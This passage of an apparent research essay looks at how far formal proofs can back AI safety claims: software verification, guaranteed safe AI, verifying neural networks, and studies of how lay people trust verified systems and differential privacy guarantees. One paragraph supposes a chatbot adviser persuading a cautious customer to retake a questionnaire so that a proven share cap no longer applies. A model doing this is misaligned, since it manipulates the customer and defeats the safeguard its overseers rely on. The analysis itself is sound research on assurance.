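AI has made proofs far cheaper to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program vast numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. The researchers turned the outcome that each test checks for into a statement about all inputs up to a certain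 size:

For every input x smaller than 64 MB: the test program, run on x, exits normally.

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs. They cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls the code, or about two per library. They apply to a program that does one thing at a time with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. Most real-world software runs on other types. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are much more common and harder to model.

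An image library that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy Anthropic's property as long as it did not crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The no-crash proof is very strong evidence against crashes under the stated conditions (it has a very high likelihood ratio), because a program that crashes under those conditions cannot have such a proof, but it may be almost no evidence against wrong answers (a ratio close to 1).

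Claude also proved richer properties in the same project. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, it proved that the Linux kernel's version of a compression method conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that the interpreter followed a formal account of how Python behaves. That proof did not establish that the interpreter behaved like the real Python, so the researchers tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the rest were known edge cases.

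*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof about the security of the messaging service Signal. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and a description of how the processor works. This is a large gain, because experts can review that many lines. But the proof covered a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messaging, not the whole Signal library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. Ferreira's (2026) headline, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, omits that limit.

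For ordinary software, a proof can strongly support the claim that a program is safe if the proved property is the one that users need. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a proof that its 8,700 lines of code do exactly what the specification requires for every input. Experts spent years on that specification. A proof that a program won't crash is also useful, but it shows only that the program is safe from the kinds of crashes that the proof covers.

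### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Signal's users mainly need its software to keep messages secret, but the harms people fear from advanced AI happen out in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to cover those harms. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can audit, that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

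For FinBot, the world model would have to include financial markets. Suppose it assumes that bonds hold their value and that yearly returns on shares follow a bell curve with an average of 5% and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 12%. The specification allows a cautious customer at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing over a tenth of her money in a year. If FinBot puts 30% of her money in shares and the rest in bonds, she loses that much only if share prices fall by more than a third, which has a chance of about 0.7 in a thousand under the model. The verifier can therefore prove that FinBot meets the specification. But if the true standard deviation is 20%, the proof is still valid even though the customer's actual risk is about 28 in a thousand, forty times higher.

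Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that this problem is general, because proofs are about symbols and the world is too complicated to describe accurately enough. For example, some people hoped to prove that a machine for making DNA could never produce anything dangerous. Dickson objected that knowing which sequences would harm people would require a model of the human body far beyond any that exists.

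Ammann, who worked on the original proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees were never meant to be absolute, and that a world model can allow for what its makers don't know. FinBot's verifier might accept only a proof that holds for every spread between 10% and 20%. The 30% limit would then fail, and the bank would have to lower it to about 17%. Cautious customers would give up some growth in return for a guarantee that holds in rougher markets. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggested monitoring the world model's predictions and switching to a safer mode if they turn out to be wrong.

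This reply is convincing where engineers can bound what they don't know, as they roughly can with share prices. It is much less convincing for the ways a persuasive chatbot could harm a lonely person, because nobody knows how to list them, let alone bound them. A DNA synthesis machine could provably refuse every sequence on a list, but that would not protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many serious harms can be bounded in this way.

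Later work has supported the part of the proposal about proofs more than the part about models. AI now writes proofs on a scale that would have seemed unrealistic in 2024. But Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked leading AI systems to write formal models of existing software, the results scored nearly 100% on syntax and only about 46% on whether they matched the code. The researchers could check those models against the code, but a model of society has no such reference, and the chance that it is wrong could easily exceed the tiny probability of harm stated in the guarantee.

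### Neural networks and language models

Claude's proofs about software libraries don't prove anything about Claude itself. But engineers can prove properties of a small neural network much as they did for FinBot's formula. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Once the engineers fix which units are at zero, the network becomes a linear formula. The proof is difficult because there are so many cases to cover. With 300 units, there can be up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90.

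In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to rule out most combinations without examining each one. They applied it to 45 networks of this size, prototypes for a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. They proved some safety properties and found counterexamples to others, and a few checks ran out of time.

These networks suited the method because their inputs were a few physical quantities, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the engineers could write down which situations were dangerous. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and no one has a formula for which pixels show a pedestrian. Proofs about classifiers usually concern robustness. They can show that a slightly altered picture of a pedestrian will get the same label as the original, but not that the label is correct. A proof can therefore be good evidence that a small network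 with measured inputs is safe, but it is much weaker evidence for a network that has to recognise things.

Large language models are even harder to verify. For AI, Wing replaces the environment E with D, a model of the data the system will meet, and building D requires assumptions about how unseen data relates to the training data. A prompt of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^500 forms. There is also no formula that defines a harmless answer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a minimum accuracy for transformers, the type of network behind language models, but only for tiny ones that pick the largest of a few numbers.

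Other proofs about language models do not concern the models' behaviour. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tool that lets a customer verify which model answered her prompt, at 70 to 95 times the usual amount of computation. This could help outsiders confirm that a company is running the model it assessed, but it would not show whether that model is safe.

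More useful proofs may concern the ordinary software around a language model. Suppose the bank replaces FinBot's formula with a language model that chats to customers. It also adds a short program that stops cautious customers from receiving any portfolio with more than 30% in shares. Engineers can prove that this program works whatever the language model does, provided no recommendation can bypass it. But the language model might persuade a cautious customer to retake the questionnaire and give bolder answers, and the program would then correctly let through a portfolio with 80% in shares.

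## How lay people respond to being told a system is proved correct

A bank can tell a customer that its adviser is mathematically verified whether engineers have proved the property she needs or one that is no use to her. Premise 2 requires only that this claim change how much she trusts the adviser. Two studies have examined this directly, and they appear to disagree. In an experiment, people trusted a verified investment adviser no more than an unverified one, but in a survey, nearly nine in ten people said that mathematical correctness would make them more willing to use a password manager.

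### Trust and investment in the FinBot experiment

The four groups in the experiment by Tausch and colleagues differed only in their adviser until people had invested. Everyone answered the same questions about their finances and saw the same portfolio of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. The researchers assigned the advisers at random, so any large difference between the groups probably came from how they had described the adviser.

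| | FinBot, no assurance | FinBot, certified | FinBot, verified | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 130 | 133 | 128 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Perceived dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

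Contrary to the researchers' prediction, trust in the verified FinBot was 0.12 points lower than trust in the unassured one, a gap that could be due to chance. The study was large enough for the lack of a clear difference to be informative. Given the group sizes and the spread of answers, the proof's true effect on trust probably lies between a fall of 0.34 points and a rise of 0.10.

The effect on investment is less clear. The three FinBot groups did not differ significantly in either test Tausch and colleagues ran (p = 0.54 and p = 0.42). Differences at least this large would turn up about half the time if the notices had no effect. Tausch and colleagues ask in their title whether verification might be "decisive for investment behavior", and their main reason for thinking it might be is the medians of €65,000 and €50,000.

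Participants favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, and when few people choose amounts in between, a handful of different answers can move the median by thousands of euros. The mean was only about €4,300 higher with the proof than with no assurance, and the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of €3,000 to a rise of €12,000. A proof may well persuade people to invest more, but this experiment does not establish it.

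Tausch and colleagues suggest that assurances might affect people's behaviour without their noticing, which would explain why investment rose and trust did not. But the rise may be due to chance, so it seems too early to explain it. Trust scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in investment, so the questionnaire measured something relevant to the decision, but the proof had no visible effect on those scores.

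The proof did raise one rating, which was how well people felt they understood their adviser. Those with the verified FinBot agreed more with statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works" than those with the unassured one. Some of this increase may be justified, because the questions also covered the adviser's limitations and the notice mentioned one. But nobody tested whether participants understood FinBot, and the main text of the notice did not explain how FinBot chose investments. Tausch and colleagues regard the greater sense of understanding as a benefit of verification. It could also be a risk, because a customer who thinks she understands FinBot has less reason to ask what the proof leaves out.

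Several features of the experiment could have hidden an effect on trust. Participants had nothing at stake, few people know what formal verification is, and the researchers did not explain it at length. The notices for the certificate and the proof also included warnings about their limits, and the certificate's said that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". The unassured FinBot came with no warning, so these warnings, which an advertiser would probably leave out, may have offset any trust gained from the rest of each notice.

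Still, Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier study, co-authored by one of them, in which a seal guaranteeing mathematical proof did not raise trust either, although people considered such seals important. They plan to repeat the FinBot experiment with real incentives and a fuller explanation of what verification means.

Profits and losses affected trust far more than the notices did. Participants who learned that their investment had grown trusted their adviser about one point more on the five-point scale than those who learned that it had shrunk. They also rated its dependability at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42. The outcome accounted for roughly 28% of the variation in trust, and the difference between the three FinBot notices for 0.3%. The researchers had told everyone that the market was partly responsible for the outcome.

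Tausch and colleagues consider this a problem because a proof is better evidence of an adviser's quality than five years of returns that depend heavily on luck. The proof is better evidence of how FinBot handles risk, but it does not cover whether FinBot makes money, and the returns are at least weak evidence of that.

The experiment also tested whether failure damages trust more when a system has been proved correct. Among participants who lost money, the fall in trust differed between the advisers (p = 0.038), but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any two advisers. The human adviser, who was the most trusted at the start, seemed to lose the most trust. Mistrust and perceived dependability showed no such pattern. These results don't support the idea that a proof makes failure more damaging, but they don't refute it either, because there was little sign that this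 proof had raised the expectations that a failure would violate.

### What people say they want from a password manager

Many people are reluctant to trust password managers, which generate and store passwords. For *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (2025), Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues asked 200 people, with an average age of 26, what would make them more willing to use one. The researchers described a product that is "mathematically correct, that is, its features are as trustworthy as a mathematical proof", and avoided the term "formal verification".

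| Feature | Share who agreed it would make them more willing |
|---|---|
| Easy for beginners to use | 87.0% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a trustworthy and familiar company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the Password Manager Security Group | 76.5% |
| Tutorials and other support | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69.0% |

Carreira and colleagues invented the Password Manager Security Group to test whether people would approve of a feature just because it sounded good, and three-quarters did. Their approval wasn't foolish, since they had no way of knowing the group was fictional, and certification by a real one might be worth having. But only 20 more people out of 200 approved of mathematical correctness than approved of the invented group. Most pairs of features did not differ significantly.

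The survey is compatible with the FinBot result. Someone who agrees that a proof would make her more willing has indicated the direction of its influence but not the size, which can be estimated by comparing randomly assigned groups. Suppose researchers show 500 people an ordinary web page for a password manager, and another 500 the same page with a sentence about a proof. If most people decide by price or on a friend's advice, perhaps 200 of the first group install the product and 205 of the second. The proof has raised installations only from 40% to 41%, even though all 1,000 people could truthfully have agreed that a proof would make them more willing.

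The survey also had no comparison group. Everyone read about the proof, in words that already called the product trustworthy, and people tend to agree with favourable statements. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports a possible example of this bias in a trial of an AI system for detecting scams. Participants' average trust in AI safety advice rose from 3.89 to 4.60 out of 5 over a single guided session, and no participant's rating fell on any of four measures. The researchers thought this looked more like a wish to please, or a habit of agreeing, than a real effect. Carreira and colleagues took some precautions against this by hiding the purpose of their survey among other features and shuffling the order of the features.

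The survey is more useful for showing what people think a proof means. When asked for their reasons, 67 participants mentioned mathematics, and one wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie". More than half mentioned security. One expected a mathematically correct password manager to be harder to hack because it would create more secure passwords, although the description included no such guarantee.

The researchers had found similar confusion in an earlier, smaller study. Ten people tried a version of the password manager Bitwarden in which a green icon marked certain features as formally verified, though none of them actually were. When asked what the icon meant, five people mentioned formal verification and the other five said something about security. Three thought the proof covered the whole product, and one of them said this was because the icon had appeared in several places.

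People also cared about some guarantees much more than others. In the main survey, 96% said they would stop using a password manager that exposed their stored passwords, but only 54.5% would give up one that ignored an instruction to include two numbers in a new password. The researchers explained their icon using the guarantee that generated passwords meet a minimum length as an example of a verified property. A company could call its product "mathematically correct" because of a proof like that, and customers might conclude that nobody can steal their passwords.

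### Whether people can check a specification for themselves

Publishing the specification might prevent such misunderstandings. Many researchers have described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret because each symbol has an exact meaning. Temporal logic, for example, is a formal language for rules about what must happen and when. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made this kind of claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on people.

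One study tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting positions in a game of capture the flag and a set of rules that a robot would obey, and had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win. Suppose the rules require the robot to fetch the flag and return home within 30 moves, but do not forbid it to run into an opponent, which loses the game. Many routes that obey these rules win, but the rules do not guarantee a win because the robot could obey them and still hit an opponent.

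Participants answered correctly 45% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the three possible answers. Presenting the rules as formulas, in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win but usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss, perhaps because many stopped after finding one way to win. Missing a possible loss is the worse mistake for safety, because it means approving a faulty specification. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were as confident when wrong as when right.

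Siu and colleagues warn against applying these figures directly to professionals who check real robots, because the task was new to every participant and mistakes had only minor consequences. But real specifications would probably be harder. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rules in the experiment were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

Practice with examples does not seem to solve the problem, at least in one session. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked some participants to draw routes that obeyed the rules before they answered. They took about twice as long and scored 66% or 67%, not significantly better than the 62% scored by people who drew nothing. This version of the task had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. Even engineers at Bosch, surveyed for *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification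 Results and their Explanation* (2023), found verification results hard to interpret, though they thought formal methods could make their systems safer.

In *Formal verification for human-centred trust in AI*, Salehi Fathabadi (2026) argues that current verification cannot produce genuine public trust, partly because technical correctness without human understanding risks becoming "certification theatre". She proposes that engineers build the values of the people concerned into what they verify. She illustrates the proposal with a case about coordinating autonomous vehicles, but has not tested it on users. Consulting people could help engineers choose properties that matter, such as the secrecy of stored passwords. But someone would still have to check that the engineers had translated those values correctly, and most participants in the capture-the-flag experiments could not have done this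 reliably, even with the rules in English.

People may respond better to a claim of proof when they already know what the proof should establish. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari et al., 2026) studied 23 students using a tool that translates their mathematical proofs into the formal language Lean, checks them and reports the results in ordinary language. When the tool marked a whole proof as verified, students who had doubted it did not immediately become more confident. One student, whose initial confidence was 2 out of 5, said, "Oh, it says it's correct, that's surprising", and became more confident only after checking that each step matched what they had meant. A careful user of a proof should behave roughly this way. But in three cases students did not notice that the tool had proved something different from what they had written, usually because it had marked the step green and they were focused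 on the steps it had rejected.

### Mathematics as evidence and as prestige

Telling people about a proof could raise their trust in a product either because they treat the proof as evidence about the product or because mathematics impresses them. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) isolated the effect of mathematical prestige. Two hundred American adults with postgraduate degrees read two genuine research abstracts, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about former prisoners looking for work, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence included an equation whose symbols corresponded to nothing in the study.

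Adding the sentence to the abstract raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, although it was no evidence of quality and a careful reader might have counted it against the research. The gain was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the altered abstract 1.3 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

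Eriksson suspected that people without mathematical training cannot criticise an equation and so give it the benefit of the doubt, but did not test this. The overall effect was modest and no direct replication seems to have appeared, so the result is weak evidence by itself. It does resemble a 2008 finding by Weisberg and colleagues, which Eriksson cites, that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

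Prestige alone was not enough to make people trust the verified FinBot more, perhaps because participants could also consider the bank, the portfolio and their own opinions of cryptocurrencies, whereas Eriksson's readers had only a paragraph to judge. The effect of prestige is easier to find in what people say. In the study by Guo and colleagues, 20 of the 23 students found it useful to know that formal code lay behind the tool's feedback, even though reading the code told them nothing more that they needed. One trusted the system more "because I know there is code behind". That need not be naive, since somebody can check the code. It would be less reasonable for a bank's customer to feel the same way about a proof that no outsider has seen.

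For proofs about AI systems, premise 2 therefore has little support so far. People say that a proof would persuade them, but when researchers randomly assigned some people to read about one, they found no gain in trust and could not tell whether investment had increased. The effect may differ for real products, where people have money at stake and the advertising omits the warnings.

It is also unclear whether any effect on trust would come from the evidence a proof provides or from the prestige of mathematics. If a proof that FinBot's percentages add up to 100 raised trust as much as the proof about risk, the effect would come from prestige. Tausch and colleagues compared a proof with a certificate, and Carreira and colleagues included an empty certificate but no empty proof, so neither study can separate evidence from prestige. Privacy guarantees make such comparisons easier, because their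 strength is a number that researchers can vary.

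## Differential privacy: does trust follow the strength of a guarantee?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from statistics that include her data. Apple, Google and Microsoft have used it, and so did the US Census Bureau for the 2020 census. Its strength depends on an adjustable number. If premise 3 is right that stronger arguments change trust more than weak ones do, people should be more willing to share their data when that number is set to give more protection.

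Researchers have presented the guarantee of differential privacy to thousands of lay people in experiments. The evidence is indirect because the experiments were not about the safety of AI systems and mostly measured willingness to share data, which is closer to reliance than to trust.

### What epsilon means for one employee

*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a company that asks a team whether they feel adequately supported by their manager, then tells the manager how many people answered no. One employee wants to answer no but fears retaliation. The manager already knows that everyone else will answer yes, so a count of 1 would reveal the employee's answer. To protect her, the company adds a random number to the count, so the manager might receive 0.3, 2.1 or −1.4.

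Differential privacy requires any given report to be almost as likely with her answer as without it. Formally, a randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller epsilon (ε) means more noise and stronger protection. Any report is at most e^ε times as likely if she takes part as it would be if she stayed out, so e^ε is the highest likelihood ratio that a report can have as evidence about her answer. At an ε of 0.1, this limit is about 1.1. The company can't choose the smallest possible ε, because too much noise would make the count useless.

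If the report is above 0.5, the manager's best guess is that she answered no. With the usual type of noise, the chance of such a report is ½ × e^(−ε/2) if she stays out and 1 − ½ × e^(−ε/2) if she takes part.

| ε | e^ε | Reports in 100 that suggest she answered no, if she stays out | The same, if she takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 18 | 82 |
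| 4 | 54.6 | 7 | 93 |

When ε is 0.1, taking part hardly changes what the manager will think, but when ε is 4, it almost exposes the participant. Both companies could truthfully say they use differential privacy.

Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, worry that companies will exploit this. "Privacy theater" is protection that makes people feel safer while doing little or nothing for their privacy. Apple did not publish its ε at first, and researchers who worked it out from the software found that it was much higher than academics usually considered reasonable.

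The protection also depends on where the noise enters. In the central model, an organisation collects everyone's true data and adds noise only to what it publishes. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything. A hacker who breaks into the organisation's database gets true data under the central model but only noisy data under the local one, even if ε is the same.

### Whether people share more when the odds are better

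Nanayakkara and colleagues asked 963 people in the United States to imagine being the employee. Most of them read about one of the four values of ε, in one of three formats. Some read the odds in sentences, and others also saw them as a grid of icons. The rest saw five reports the manager might receive if they took part and five if they did not, but no odds. Of the two comparison groups, one was offered no protection and the other read a general description of differential privacy that left out ε.

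People became less willing to share as the protection weakened. Each increase of 1 in ε cut the odds of sharing by about 19%. If 70 people in 100 would share at an ε of 0.1, this trend implies that about 51 would at an ε of 4. This is good evidence for premise 3, although the decline is small for a change that takes the employee from nearly hidden to nearly exposed. Some people had reasons to answer that were unrelated to privacy, such as refusing to lie or wanting better conditions for colleagues.

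People who read the numbers in sentences had about twice the odds of sharing as people with no protection, and slightly more than twice the odds of people who read the general description. Describing differential privacy without giving ε therefore seems to have persuaded people no more than offering no protection at all.

People who saw the sample reports did worst on two true-or-false questions about the manager's likely beliefs, yet they were the most willing to share. Their odds of sharing were nearly four times those of people who read the general description. A company that wanted more data would therefore have a reason to choose the format that people understood least. The 19% figure combines all three formats, so it does not show that people who saw sample reports followed ε as closely as people who saw the odds.

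People can also respond to the strength of a privacy guarantee when they experience different levels of it. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Bullek and colleagues in which people answered sensitive questions while a randomising method altered some of their answers. Everyone tried three levels of protection and then chose one for a final, very sensitive question. Three-quarters chose the strongest, but a fifth chose the weakest, mainly because they wanted to answer truthfully and random changes felt like lying. Companies rarely let customers compare levels of protection in this way.

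### What people conclude from ordinary descriptions

Companies seldom publish odds like those in the table. *I Need a Better Description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2023) collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic papers, and condensed them into six typical ones. One called it "the gold standard in data privacy and protection". Another said that "individuals incur almost no risk by joining the dataset".

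They then asked 1,208 people whether they would share their salary with a pay-transparency campaign or their medical records with a research charity. None of the six descriptions made people significantly more willing to share than a group that read no description.

The descriptions did change what people believed. Those who read that there was almost no risk had 2.6 times the odds of thinking that a hacker could not learn their information. That belief is correct under the local model but wrong under the central one, and none of the six descriptions said which model applied, so anyone who formed the right expectation did so by luck.

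An earlier survey by the same researchers helps explain why higher expectations did not lead to more sharing. Without mentioning differential privacy, the researchers asked 1,216 people which kinds of leak they would want to know more about before sharing. For each leak a person chose, the researchers said that there was no risk, that the risk was the same as that of someone breaking into the person's bank account in the next year, or that it was higher than that.

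Among people who chose hacking as a concern, the odds of sharing were 1.9 times as high with the bank-account risk, and 3 times as high with no risk, as with the higher risk. People therefore respond to the strength of protection against something they fear. But only 41% chose leaks through published charts, the one kind that differential privacy prevents under both models, and the stated risk of those leaks had no clear effect on sharing.

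Smart and colleagues tested for privacy theater more directly. They asked 308 people in the United States to share which of 200 websites they had visited in the past year. The researchers said that, before the upload, software would randomly change 49% of the yes-or-no answers under the strongest protection, 25% under the middle level and 1% under the weakest. Those who agreed to share saw a progress bar and believed that their data was uploading, though the researchers collected nothing.

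These levels had ε values of 9, 220 and 920, all higher than the manager's 4, because ε adds up across answers. At the middle level, each of the 200 answers contributes about 1.1, for a total of 220. At the strongest level, each answer is little better than a coin toss, so the whole list, with an ε of 9, reveals less about any one website than an ε of 4 reveals about the employee. A lay reader who compared 9 with 4 would wrongly conclude that the employee was better protected.

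Participants read one of three explanations: Uber's, which left out ε; Apple's, which gave ε without explaining what it meant; or the researchers' own, with a rough estimate of how many of the 200 answers would change. The researchers expected people who read Uber's text to share too much when protection was weak, but neither the explanation nor the level of protection had a significant effect. 76% of people gave the same answer they had given before reading about any protection. Only 36% had been unwilling to share at first, and many of the others said they had nothing to hide, wanted to help or trusted the researchers.

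This result is only partly reassuring because, although vague descriptions did not seem to trick people into sharing, clear ones did not seem to discourage them either. With about 34 people in each of the nine groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the group that read the clear explanation of the weakest protection, none of the nine people who had initially refused changed their minds. This suggested that clarity might help cautious people, but a larger replication did not support the idea.

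Participants also thought they understood more than they did. In this experiment, 59% realised that an attacker would not know for certain which sites a person had visited, and 39% realised the same about the researchers.

### Whether the name of a technique matters

In *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Agahari, Dirksen and colleagues (2025) asked 1,457 people in the United Kingdom to imagine selling their driving data through an online marketplace. One group read that the marketplace would see their data but give buyers only summaries. Another read that it used multi-party computation, which differs from differential privacy and lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. The third group read a similar description of "Data Computation Protection", a technique the researchers had made up.

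| | Marketplace sees the data | Real technique | Invented technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control over data (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 3.51 | 3.55 |
| Willingness to share (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 3.08 | 3.02 |
| Trust in the marketplace's operator (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

The real technique had no significant advantage over the invented one on any measure, and its true advantage in willingness to share is probably under 0.2 points. Agahari and colleagues conclude that people respond to the general description rather than the technology, and that companies could use such claims to give people a false sense of privacy.

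Participants responded reasonably, because both descriptions promised much the same protection and neither gave any sign that one technique was fictional. Respondents to the password-manager survey likewise had no way to know that one group was invented. The experiment shows that people cannot tell whether a claim is true, but they might still notice when one description claims more than another.

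### Describing consequences instead of the process

Xiong and colleagues had people imagine a health app that asked 14 questions, half of them about sensitive matters such as income and drug use. Their first descriptions defined differential privacy and named organisations that used it. People who read these were more willing to let the app's server use their sensitive answers than people who read only about the benefits of sharing.

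But people were slightly more generous under the central model than under the local one (54% of answers versus 50%), even though the local model protects them better. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the organisations' names, so familiar names may have mattered more than the guarantee.

People favoured the local model only when the descriptions said that a break-in at the company could expose their information under the central model but not under the local one. Given those descriptions, they opted out of 13.6% of questions under the central model and 10.9% under the local one. Explaining that the software added noise before sending the data did not lead people to favour the local model.

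Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) mention in *Models Matter* that Kühtreiber and colleagues repeated this work with German participants. Smart's team took the idea of stating consequences further by designing a label, inspired by food nutrition labels, that shows whether each of five groups could see a person's data: hackers, police with a court order, the organisation's employees, its partners and readers of its published charts.

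They tested eight explanations on 698 people, who imagined giving medical records to a charity. Explanations with the label led to about one more correct answer out of five than the best earlier text by Xiong and colleagues, while a description of the process alone did no better than that text. The label had an advantage because the questions were about exactly the leaks it listed, but someone deciding whether to share would also need to know about those leaks.

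None of the explanations significantly changed willingness to share, but the model of differential privacy did. The local model multiplied the odds of sharing by about 1.5 and the odds of greater trust in the charity by about 1.7. Trust therefore followed the strength of protection to some extent, even though people understood the local model less well.

Only one explanation raised trust above the level of the earlier text, and it combined the label with a short account of the process. The researchers suggest that people are sceptical of promises that come with no account of how they work. This is plausible, but the effect disappeared when the researchers added a metaphor to that explanation, and one significant result in seven comparisons could easily be due to chance.

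### Why the experiments disagree

Xiong and colleagues found that descriptions increased the sharing of sensitive data, but Cummings and colleagues found no increase, probably partly because the two studies counted different people. Xiong and colleagues asked people to identify the technique they had just read about, showed the description again to anyone who answered wrong, and excluded those who were still wrong at the end, so their results describe people who had taken in the description. Cummings and colleagues gave people one sentence and did not test them on it, which is closer to what happens on a real website.

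Cummings and colleagues also suggest that descriptions often address the wrong fear. A person who worries that the charity will pass on her records gains little from being told they are safe from hackers. Nanayakkara and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting everyone with the same threat, a vengeful manager, and stating the odds of that outcome. More than three-quarters of their participants said they were concerned about it. Most people in the browsing experiment had little fear to begin with, so a guarantee could do little to reassure them.

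Another possibility is that people follow ε only in imaginary decisions. The browsing experiment was the only one of the large studies in which people believed they were really giving up data, and it found no effect. Imaginary scenarios also draw attention to the protection, which busy people might overlook in real life. Researchers could test this by asking people for data that most want to keep private, stating the odds of a specific harm, and assigning ε at random.

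For now, premise 3 has some support. In hypothetical decisions, people prefer stronger protection when they learn what it means for a harm they care about. Companies' descriptions mostly leave this out, so people can end up trusting a weak guarantee about as much as a strong one.

### What carries over to AI safety claims

Calling a system "mathematically verified" is like calling it "differentially private" without stating ε. Customers learn what kind of argument exists but not how much it establishes, so they may assume whatever protection they hope for. Some readers of the six descriptions did this when they expected protection from hackers. FinBot's cautious customers would probably learn more from being told that it will never recommend putting more than 30% of their money into shares than from being told that a proof exists.

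The more encouraging finding, that people's willingness to share data can follow the strength of the guarantee, is harder to transfer to AI safety arguments. With the same data and the same model, a smaller ε always means a stronger guarantee, and experts can calculate ε from the procedure. The guarantee holds whatever the manager already knows, although the odds in the table assume that the manager started out thinking yes and no were equally likely.

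AI safety rarely has a single agreed parameter of this kind. Suppose one bank's chatbot almost never recommends an unsuitable portfolio but sometimes reveals customers' details, while another bank's chatbot does the reverse. Neither is safer overall unless people agree on how to weigh the two harms. The banks could publish a number for each harm, but might leave some harms out, and some of the numbers would depend on assumptions about the world, as FinBot's chance of a large loss did.

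Employees also get less feedback than FinBot's customers. The customers can watch their balances, but an employee may never find out whether a report exposed her, so she has to rely on the description.

The closest parallel to differential privacy is an AI system with one main harm that engineers can limit. Researchers could tell groups of cautious customers that FinBot has a proven cap on shares, changing only the cap between groups, to 10%, 30% or 60%. If investment did not vary with the cap, customers would be investing because there was a proof, regardless of what it proved.

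## How people respond to stated failure rates and probabilities

With a proven cap on shares, FinBot's customers would know what it will never recommend. Engineers cannot rule out most AI failures by proof, so a developer may instead state how often the system fails or how likely it is to cause harm. These figures look alike on a web page even when developers obtained them in very different ways.

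### Measured frequencies, modelled probabilities and expert beliefs

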